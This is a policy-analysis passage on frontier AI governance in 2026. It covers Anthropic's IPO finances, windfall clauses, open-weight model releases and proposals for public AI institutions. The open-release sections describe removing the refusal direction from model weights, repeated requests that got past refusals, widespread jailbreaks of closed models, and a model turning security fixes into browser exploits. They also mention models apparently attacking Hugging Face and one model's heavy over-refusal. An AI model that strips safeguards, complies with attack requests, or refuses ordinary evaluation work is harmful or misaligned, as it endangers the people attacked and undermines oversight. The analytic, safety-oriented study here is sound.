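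Future spending puts more pressure on Anthropic, because it would still have to pay for its data centres if it delayed a model for safety. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would come to about $90 billion a year, a third more than current revenue.

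*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can also tie $30 billion of the funding to revenue targets. A long delay could therefore reduce both Anthropic's sales and its funding. The founders' 50.1% stops shareholders from replacing the board, but it doesn't protect the company from suppliers who want to be paid or customers who prefer a rival's newer model.

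Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will give evaluators access whether or not its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In the filing, Anthropic also describes self-improving AI as central to its business and warns that without it the company will lose to rivals. The trust may well agree with this strategy, but a trustee who disagreed would be opposing a plan that investors had just spent $81 billion on.

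OpenAI faces similar pressure as it prepares to sell shares, reportedly in 2027 or sooner. Fried thinks the company might ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 commitments if investors dislike them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could value Anthropic's shares less because of its public benefit status, but the shares showed no sign of a serious discount on their first day of trading.

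### What securities law brings into the open

A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose what a reasonable investor would want to know, and it can be sued for misleading statements. After the sale, it must publish results every quarter and report certain important events within days.

Anthropic's filing made public facts that the company had kept private. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that the filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Outsiders can use such figures to estimate how fast Anthropic's computing power will grow, which would help anyone trying to set or check a limit on training.

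Securities law is meant to serve investors, though, so the disclosures it requires reveal much more about costs than about dangerous AI abilities. Companies can leave some commercially sensitive terms out of the contracts they file. They have to disclose a safety finding only if it matters to the value of their shares, and a risk that would fall mostly on people other than investors may not affect that value.

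### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A company that signs one promises to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large compared with the world economy. Signing costs little at first because such profits are unlikely and no company yet knows whether it will be the one to earn them.

Suppose the world produces $120 trillion of goods and services a year. A clause might take nothing from annual profits below 0.1% of that, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10%. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would pay as follows:

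| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| Next $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| Last $800 billion | 20% | $160 billion |
| Total: $2,000 billion | 8.5% on average | $170.8 billion |

A company with a profit of $200 billion, which few have ever approached, would pay only $800 million. Anthropic would owe nothing because it has an operating loss.

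The clause mainly addresses who benefits from AI, and it would do little to slow a race unless the rates were much higher. If a company in Gan's model had to give away 8.5% of the prize for winning, the racing hurdle would fall only from about 8.3% to 7.9% a month. Enforcement is another weakness, because a company could avoid reporting profits by reinvesting them, and one that earned $2 trillion a year might be powerful enough to get the terms changed.

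No frontier developer appears to have signed such a clause, so it has not changed any decision. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns had a similar aim, but OpenAI removed it as very large profits became more plausible and it needed more capital. This is a reason to doubt that a voluntary pledge would last until it became expensive to keep.

Anthropic has instead put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would be worth about $16 billion per founder at that price. The fund already holds its shares, so it doesn't have to wait for profits to reach a distant threshold, but its portion does not rise if profits become extreme. The founders can give away their wealth without losing control, because the Class F share keeps its votes.

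### Better norms or another competitor

Supporters of mission-led companies argue that one careful company at the frontier can raise standards for the rest. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within about eight months. Other companies followed, and California now requires large developers to publish one. Anthropic also let METR's staff work inside the company a month before OpenAI announced its own agreements with evaluators. Anthropic wasn't the only influence, since the British government had asked companies for safety policies before its 2023 summit, but rivals do seem to copy practices that a leading company has shown to be workable.

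The opposing argument is that each new company also joins the race. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. In Gan's model, a third racing company makes a catastrophe considerably more likely. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati later left OpenAI to start rival AI companies, and Gioino notes that neither gave independent guardians power over investors. If Anthropic had not been founded, however, its founders might have strengthened OpenAI, and Musk or Meta might have become the third racing company anyway.

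The evidence for better norms is strongest for practices where companies give up little, such as publishing a framework or admitting evaluators. It is much weaker on pace, because a company that slows down alone loses customers. Mission-led companies might still help slow the pace by asking for rules that bind everyone. Amodei's call to slow down quickly drew support from the heads of rival companies, which an academic making the same proposal would be unlikely to have received. But no binding limit on speed had followed by early December.

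## Open release of models, data and research

Outside evaluators usually need a company's permission to examine its models. A developer that publishes a model gives up this control, because anyone, including rivals, criminals and scientists it never invited, can then download, test and change the model.

### What each degree of openness lets outsiders check

Developers use the word "open" for several kinds of release, which give outsiders very different powers.

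| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| A research paper | Judge the method and try to repeat it | Whether the paper leaves out something important |
| The weights | Run any test, study the model's inner workings, retrain it and keep a copy that never changes | What the model learned from |
| The training code | Look for mistakes in how the developer trained the model | How the data affected the result |
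| The training data | Search for dangerous or personal material, and for test questions the model had already seen | Very little, if they also have the weights and code and can afford to repeat the training |

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on the Hugging Face website (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). A scientist with enough computing power can measure how often this open-weight model helps with a cyberattack, but can't look up which training texts gave it that ability. Most open releases have the same limit. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

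The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3, a fully open model, in November 2025. It published the weights, data and code, along with copies of the model from different stages of training. Anyone can search the data to see whether the model had seen a test question during training. No company in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed this about its own models. However, the largest OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion. Findings from OLMo may not hold for models almost 90 times its size.

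Some safety research is impossible without the weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that in each one, refusing a harmful request depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. Removing the pattern made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Someone who can only send prompts to a model could not have discovered this. The study helps developers understand why safeguards are fragile, but also gives attackers a way to remove them with little computing power.

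### Open models in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. By this measure Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model. On 3 December it was 93 days behind the closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The research group behind Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses its own index and has also measured skill at cyberattacks. So has the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

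| Measured by | Open-weight models | Skill | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The leading ones | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The leading ones since January | General | About 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, during 2025 | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 10 months |
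| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the table doesn't show whether the gap in cyber skills has started to widen again. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap larger.

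The gap also depends on the task. In a comparison Amazon (2026) published when it released Ergo in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a public coding test, slightly more than Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%, Ergo 20.5% and Kimi 13.1%. Other people can't repeat Amazon's private tests, but Fable 5.2 also scored about twice as much as Kimi on Terminal-Bench Science, which is public. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed models also tend to be more robust than open ones with the same scores. Open models are therefore probably further behind on long, independent work than a three-month lag suggests, and that kind of work matters most for automated research and serious cyberattacks.

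Chinese companies make most of the popular open models. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of them. But Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed, according to Epoch AI.

Meta used to publish the weights of its best models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only as a service. In October it released the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes this as a reversal. But Meta is keeping its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself for security and performance reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

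Meta and Amazon say they release weights to benefit others, but both also have commercial reasons. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents the release as a way to bring AI's benefits to everyone and advance safety work across the field. Amazon says its customers want control over their AI. Amazon also rents out computers, so it can earn money from a model it gives away. A company whose best model trails the leaders loses fewer sales by publishing it, which helps explain why none of the three leading developers publishes its best model. Commercial reasons can change quickly. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble, possibly before the end of 2026.

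### The case for openness

Open release allows outsiders to test a model without the developer's consent. AISI, the US government's CAISI and the safety non-profit SaferAI all tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks at its release, but significantly less capable than the best closed American models. None of the three testers needed an agreement with Z.ai, and Z.ai could not redact their results. Without open weights, an American agency would have little chance of examining a Chinese model this closely unless the two governments agreed to it.

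Open models also make it easier for scientists to repeat each other's experiments. If a company updates or withdraws a closed model, earlier experiments on it become impossible to check. As AISI notes, a developer can't change or withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded.

Some supporters of open release are more concerned with who holds power than with research. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people are justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer quoted by CSET, thinks proprietary systems will soon control most of the information people see and are more dangerous than any misuse of open ones. White House adviser David Sacks makes a commercial version of this argument in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), accusing the leading closed labs of wanting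 the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

A hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have lost nothing when Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But this independence requires expensive hardware. Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on two top-end Apple desktop computers, which a university department could afford. Kimi K3 is more than three times as large. Users still depend on the developer for the next model, which it may decide not to publish.

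Open models can make safety research much cheaper. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, attackers also benefit from the lower prices, and a cheaper model may not behave like the one a researcher wants to understand.

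### The case against openness

Nobody can take back a model's weights after people have copied them. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter, ban the people misusing it or switch the model off. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights.

The safeguards inside an open model are also weak. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the request was repeated a few times. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks on cyberattacks and potentially dangerous biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber test on it. Someone who downloaded a model with stronger safeguards could still remove them, for instance by the method Arditi and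 colleagues discovered.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on almost any request to xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can block those jailbreaks for every user at once, whereas Z.ai can fix only its own service and future versions of its model.

In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before the updated browser reaches users, so an attacker can work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who don't have the update yet. Browser makers can respond by delivering updates faster, but many organisations take weeks to install them.

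Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Papadatos has the better argument about organisations with few engineers, because they can't just download a defence and leave it to run.

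AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to its Mythos model. If open models followed after the usual four to seven months, anyone could download a comparable model between August and November. AISI warns that the pattern may not hold for Mythos, which showed one of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had measured.

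These tests measure what open models can do, not how much damage attackers have done with them or how much of that damage the same attackers could have done with a jailbroken closed model. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, which researchers can safely build and run, and weaker for biological weapons, which they can't.

### Openness about safety and openness about capability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main strategic argument against some kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper circulating by 2016. He distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects most openness to do more good than harm in the short term, because more people can use what already exists.

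The danger of openness comes later, when companies are close to building very advanced AI. Suppose one company is a year ahead and needs six months to make its system safe. It can spend the six months and still finish first. If it has published its code and methods, its rivals may be only two months behind, and it would have to skip most of the safety work to stay ahead. Openness about code and science can therefore make it impossible for a company to take any precaution that takes time and still win. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is more likely to be good, since rivals can copy a precaution without getting any closer to winning.

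Bostrom also argues that the answer depends on whose interests count. People alive today might gain from getting advanced AI sooner, even at some risk, because they could die of diseases it might cure. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would accept a long delay for a small improvement in safety.

In Gan's ideal case, all companies publish everything immediately, so none has a lead to protect and they race less. This is consistent with Bostrom's worry about partial openness, which shrinks the lead without removing it.

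In 2026 the leading developers keep their models closed and their followers publish theirs, so the leaders give away less than in Bostrom's example. Followers catch up through their own research, distillation and each other's open models. The lead is still short. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Amodei's proposed speed limits include a wait of 60 to 90 days, which could use up a public lead of that size. An American company could hardly accept such a wait for long unless Chinese developers also had to wait, although its private lead may be longer.

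A company can release its model but disclose little about safety, or the reverse. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 to everyone but published no safety framework for it. Anthropic keeps its weights private but publishes a framework and long risk reports. Anthropic's approach is usually more useful for coordinated governance, because other companies and governments can compare precautions without getting the model itself. But it is less reliable, because outsiders can't check the reports against the model.

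### How open release affects joint rules

Most proposals for joint rules assume that somebody controls each model. For closed models, inspectors could check the companies' usage records for breaches of the rules, but no complete set of records exists for an open model. Thousands of people may run copies on private computers, and some will have removed the safeguards.

Open release also makes a pause harder to enforce. Governments could stop companies from training new models, but other people could keep improving the ones already published. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much an existing model can be improved. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in further training. That training took a lot of computing power, so controls on chips would still limit what most people could do during a pause. But a group with a large data centre and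 a published model would have a head start.

States therefore have the most influence before a release, and several are trying to use it. The EU's AI Act exempts some open models from part of its paperwork, but not those powerful enough to pose what the law calls a systemic risk. The United States' voluntary scheme for testing new models reportedly excluded open ones when it began.

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, US officials considered imposing sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, adding them to a trade blacklist and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the administration backed off after protests from Silicon Valley. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had shared an open letter, signed by Meta and Microsoft, that defended open weights. Many of the signatories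 sell access to open models or the chips to run them. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration then defended open models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying from Anthropic through distillation.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a rule based on danger instead of nationality. Any model, open or closed, would have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies could sell or use it in the United States. This is a better basis for an international agreement, because China could adopt the same rule without accepting that its own companies were the problem. But the rule would only keep a failed model out of legitimate business, because a criminal could still download it from abroad.

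### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export would be banned or require a licence. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data. The ban would also cover AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information networks.

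For other restricted technology, the rules depend on how it leaves the country. The draft covers installing a restricted model abroad but not giving foreigners access to it through a website or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft was published. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

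Suppose Moonshot develops a new model that contains restricted technology. A bank in Brazil could use the model through Moonshot's service without an export licence. Moonshot would need a licence to install the model on the bank's own computers, unless it had already published the technology, in which case the exemption would apply.

Leaving services out makes sense for safety as well as for trade, because Moonshot can monitor its own service and cut off a customer. The open-source exemption is harder to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. However, controlling a file that anyone can already download would achieve little, and a first release might still need a licence under the simpler procedure, which would give Chinese officials a chance to ask for safety tests. Nothing in the draft's published aims suggests that officials would look for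 catastrophic risks in particular. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, notes that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability.

If the exemption survives, China will have chosen to keep supporting open release while it tightens other exports. An agreement with the United States to restrict open weights would then conflict with Chinese industrial policy, much more than an agreement to run the same tests before every release would.

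### Delayed release, trimmed models and research-only access

A developer can release a model in stages. OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full version in November, and watched for misuse of each version before releasing a larger one. It reported no strong evidence of misuse. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in late October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Less than two weeks is enough to find an obvious fault, but banks and hospitals need longer to prepare for new kinds of attack.

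A company that delays a model's release on its own may achieve little. Meta is holding back Muse Wonder, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat Muse Spark Open on every test in Amazon's comparison. Delays would be more useful if the main open-weight developers agreed to wait until defenders had repaired the flaws a new model could find. Such an agreement would include Chinese companies, and the American companies that joined would risk an antitrust case.

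Developers can also remove a dangerous skill before release. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking material in the model's training data. Moonshot also measured how well the model could write working attacks, and Maier calls its account of this unusually frank. But the precaution came late, because Moonshot had already published Kimi K3, which attackers can still use.

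In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues provide stronger evidence that removing data can work. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models kept their other abilities and resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing knowledge, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The method will probably work less well for hacking, because a model needs many of the same skills to write ordinary software.

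Some developers try to limit who may use the weights. A licence such as Meta's, which sets limited commercial terms for Muse Spark Open, restrains companies that could be sued but does not stop criminals. Meta tried a stricter approach in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. Someone posted them publicly within about a week. A single dishonest or careless recipient can make the weights public, so the risk grows with every researcher the company approves.

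A company can prevent most leaks by letting researchers run experiments on its computers, as it can when it gives evaluators white-box access. Arditi and colleagues could have done their study this way if the interface had let them read and change a model's internal activity. Researchers would need the company's permission, but a company that wanted credit for openness could promise to let an independent body choose the researchers.

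## Shared and public institutions for building advanced AI

Scientists would not need a company's permission to study the most advanced AI models if a public institution built and owned them. Some proposals would set up such an institution alongside today's companies, while others would forbid companies to compete with it.

Two of the best-known designs for shared AI institutions copy older organisations. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* follows CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries pay for together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) follows Intelsat, an international organisation that owned the first global network of communications satellites. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international developer with a legal monopoly. A government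 can also pay for its own computing, data and models without signing a treaty.

| Question | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | National public AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the weights? | The laboratory, which publishes the safer models | The project, with encrypted parts in each founding country | The consortium, in a sealed facility | A university or public body, which often publishes them |
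| Who sees the safety findings? | Everyone by default, but only trusted members if they are sensitive | Unsettled; the original Intelsat gave its members all technical data | Its own researchers, and others after vetting | Usually everyone |
| Who can stop a project? | The managers, or the member countries on major questions | The US on most questions; all founding governments have access to kill switches | The consortium, under voting rules still to be written | The government that pays |
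| Who pays? | The EU, member countries and some companies | Members and outside investors, in return for shares | Member countries | Taxpayers, often with gifts from companies |
| What happens to existing companies? | They carry on, and may license its models | They stop training frontier models for themselves, but may work for the project | They may build only AI below a computing limit | They carry on |

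### A laboratory on the model of CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, when many of the continent's physicists were leaving for the United States. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and richer members pay more towards its annual budget of over a billion Swiss francs. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Physicists there announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989 to help physicists share information, and CERN later let everyone use it for free.

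The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a similar laboratory for trustworthy AI. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Anthropic spends roughly that much in six months at its latest rate. Member countries' representatives would set the strategy and approve the safety rules, with advice from two boards of independent experts. Companies could contribute money and advice but would have no vote.

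The laboratory would at first publish the weights of its models. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license their weights to approved companies. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and offer those models only as a service. Staff would share information by default, and a team that hid something without a clear security reason could lose its programme.

The comparison with CERN is weakest on publishing. No company was competing to find the Higgs boson, and it could not be sold, so CERN lost nothing by announcing the discovery. If an AI laboratory published a better training method, OpenAI and every other developer could use it. Under the proposal, the laboratory would therefore publish less as its models became more powerful. This would make it less like CERN and leave outsiders with less information about its work when they most needed it.

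CERN's equipment also lasts much longer than AI chips do. Its main collider started up in 2008, whereas the Centre for Future Generations puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so members of a shared AI institution would have to keep buying new ones. Unlike CERN, the institution would probably also have to outbid technology companies for most of its staff. EuroHPC, the EU body that runs shared supercomputers, has had serious trouble recruiting specialists and reached only 36 staff in 2023.

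### An enterprise on the model of Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States chose to share satellite communications technology it could have developed alone. The US government wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a satellite network that would mainly have served rich countries. In 1964 the US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to own a global satellite system together. Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to all inventions and technical data.

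The US began with 60.1% of the votes, based on its international telephone use. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% from its partners. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the US had to persuade at least some Europeans. On certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

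Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. Cables and regional satellites later took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Forethought's proposed AI project would have nine founding members: the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would own 52% of the shares and the other eight 15% in total. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10%, even if they didn't join. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would have no vote. The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the work.

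The US could settle most questions alone, but decisions about a model's basic values, its deployment or the release of its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The founders would together hold 67% of the shares, just over two-thirds. So if other countries bought all the remaining shares and voted against a release, a single founder could block it by joining them.

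Intelsat's satellite network was much easier to share than an AI model would be, because its members needed one another's ground stations. Anyone with a decrypted copy of a model's weights could run it without the other owners. Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted weights between the founders, so that six of them would have to agree to unlock the model. However, somebody has to decrypt the model to use it, and a member could try to steal a copy then.

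Governments also had more control over satellites from the start, because they paid for much of the research and the US government owned all the American rockets. Private companies own today's leading AI models and most of the chips. Forethought hopes to win companies over with contracts, shares and training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Companies that expected to win the race alone might still prefer to fight the plan in court.

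### One developer and a ban on all others

In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban everyone else from training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations. Cloud companies would enforce the limit, since they already track how much computing their customers use. Members would also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not join or broke the rules. Companies could still build specialised systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud.

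The consortium would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would then increase their abilities slowly, and stop if it couldn't prove that the next model was safe. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

This design deals most directly with the race between companies. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, argues that a global limit on computing would let the consortium do its research without being drawn into a race. Gan's model supports this reasoning. With only one developer, the racing hurdle falls from about 8.3% to 0.25% a month, the same as under a common rule.

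That result requires an effective ban. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same ability, so Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds every year, after three years the limit would have to drop from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^22 to block the same models, and far more people could afford enough computing to exceed it. Open-weight models already in circulation would weaken the ban further.

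Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would accept the plan. They imagine that the US and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home and then turn those bans into a treaty. The consortium's staff would still vet safety findings before sharing them with researchers elsewhere, including those in member countries, because a method that made small models both safer and more capable could make large ones dangerous.

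### Public computing and public models

Governments have so far paid for much smaller projects.

| Programme | Public money | Computing power | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot since January 2024 | A federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot has relied mostly on existing budgets | Time on government supercomputers and donated cloud services | Several hundred research and teaching projects |
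| CalCompute, California's planned public cluster | None guaranteed | None yet | A design, due by January 2027 if the state funds the work |
| EU gigafactories | About €1 billion committed; more than €10 billion hoped for | Up to seven large data centres | The EU opened bidding in July 2026 |
| Apertus, a Swiss language model | About 20 million francs in grants to the wider research programme, plus supercomputer time | About 6 million chip-hours for the larger version | Two fully open models, released in September 2025 |

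NAIRR's proposed six-year budget would have covered two weeks of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026. NAIRR also depends partly on companies that its users might want to criticise. Nvidia promised the pilot $30 million of computing and software, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million of free model use for research on subjects including safety. These gifts are useful, but they don't give scientists the weights of OpenAI's models or any right to inspect the company's records.

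SB 53, the California law that requires safety frameworks, also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. A group of experts is to design the cluster, which would preferably be housed at the University of California. This part of the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it.

The EU has a larger plan, with €10 billion in public funding for AI gigafactories. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU expects this to attract another €20 billion from private investors. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, notes that little of the total has been committed and that the gigafactories will still use American chips. Even the full €30 billion would be about 4% of the $895 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend in the coming years.

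The EU's existing "AI factories" are smaller still. The Centre for Future Generations calculated in 2025 that each factory's €400 million spending limit would buy about 5,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, while OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article on the Science Business website, argues that Europe's initiatives fall far short of a real CERN for AI.

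In October 2026 the European Commission launched RAISE, a scheme to give scientists more access to AI. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind are among the first donors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations has argued that RAISE could grow into the research hub of the laboratory the Centre has proposed, if the EU designs the scheme well.

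Among public AI projects, Apertus has produced the most for its funding. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre and published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and excluded websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use them. Apertus is therefore evidence against companies' claims that this kind of openness is impractical. But the universities had no market lead to lose by publishing, and Apertus was well behind the leading commercial models when it was released. Scientists can use it to study how training data affects a model's behaviour, but not to find out what Claude or Gemini can do.

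The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. This is about a sixteenth of the threshold in California's law but six times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested, so MAGIC would have made one of the world's most open models illegal.

### Power and secrecy in public hands

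A government that controlled the world's only advanced AI could use it against its own citizens or other countries. Forethought counts this among its main doubts about an international project. It still considers a coalition of democracies safer than one government, because each member would fear a takeover by another and insist on safeguards. The kill switches, for example, are there in case the US seizes the project's data centres after AGI arrives. But half of those data centres would be in the US, and the switches would be of little use if the guards there could disconnect them.

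Leaving AI to companies also concentrates power, and their customers and neighbours have no vote. This weakens the objection that a shared institution would concentrate power. The objection is strongest against MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, which would remove every competitor, while a CERN for AI would add a developer and leave the others in place.

Public institutions can also be more secretive than companies. Researchers at MAGIC could go to prison for revealing classified information, and would work in separate groups that knew little about one another's projects. Courts can order OpenAI to hand over records, as they did with ChatGPT logs, but treaties usually protect international organisations, including CERN, from national courts. A whistleblower at such a body might have no court or regulator to turn to unless its treaty created one.

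Joint ownership would make it much easier for member governments to see safety findings. At present, Britain or Japan has to ask a company for access or hope that the US government shares what it has. As part-owners, they could have a contractual right to every test result, as Intelsat's members had a right to technical data. The public and non-member countries would benefit only if the founding treaty required publication, so the publication rules matter as much as ownership.

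### Delay, theft and the risk of another competitor

Intelsat's founders took two years to reach an agreement after the US Congress passed the law behind the project, even though only a small group of allies took part. AI developers release several generations of models in two years. The Centre for Future Generations proposes using an existing type of EU partnership to avoid negotiating a new treaty, and notes that EuroHPC was operating ten months after it was proposed. Forethought suggests temporary agreements between a few countries that leave the hardest questions for later.

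A shared AI developer needs demanding rules for starting a project and simple rules for stopping one. A board that takes three months to approve a more powerful model gives safety researchers three more months to study it, but it would be dangerous for the board to take that long to switch off a model that was attacking hospitals.

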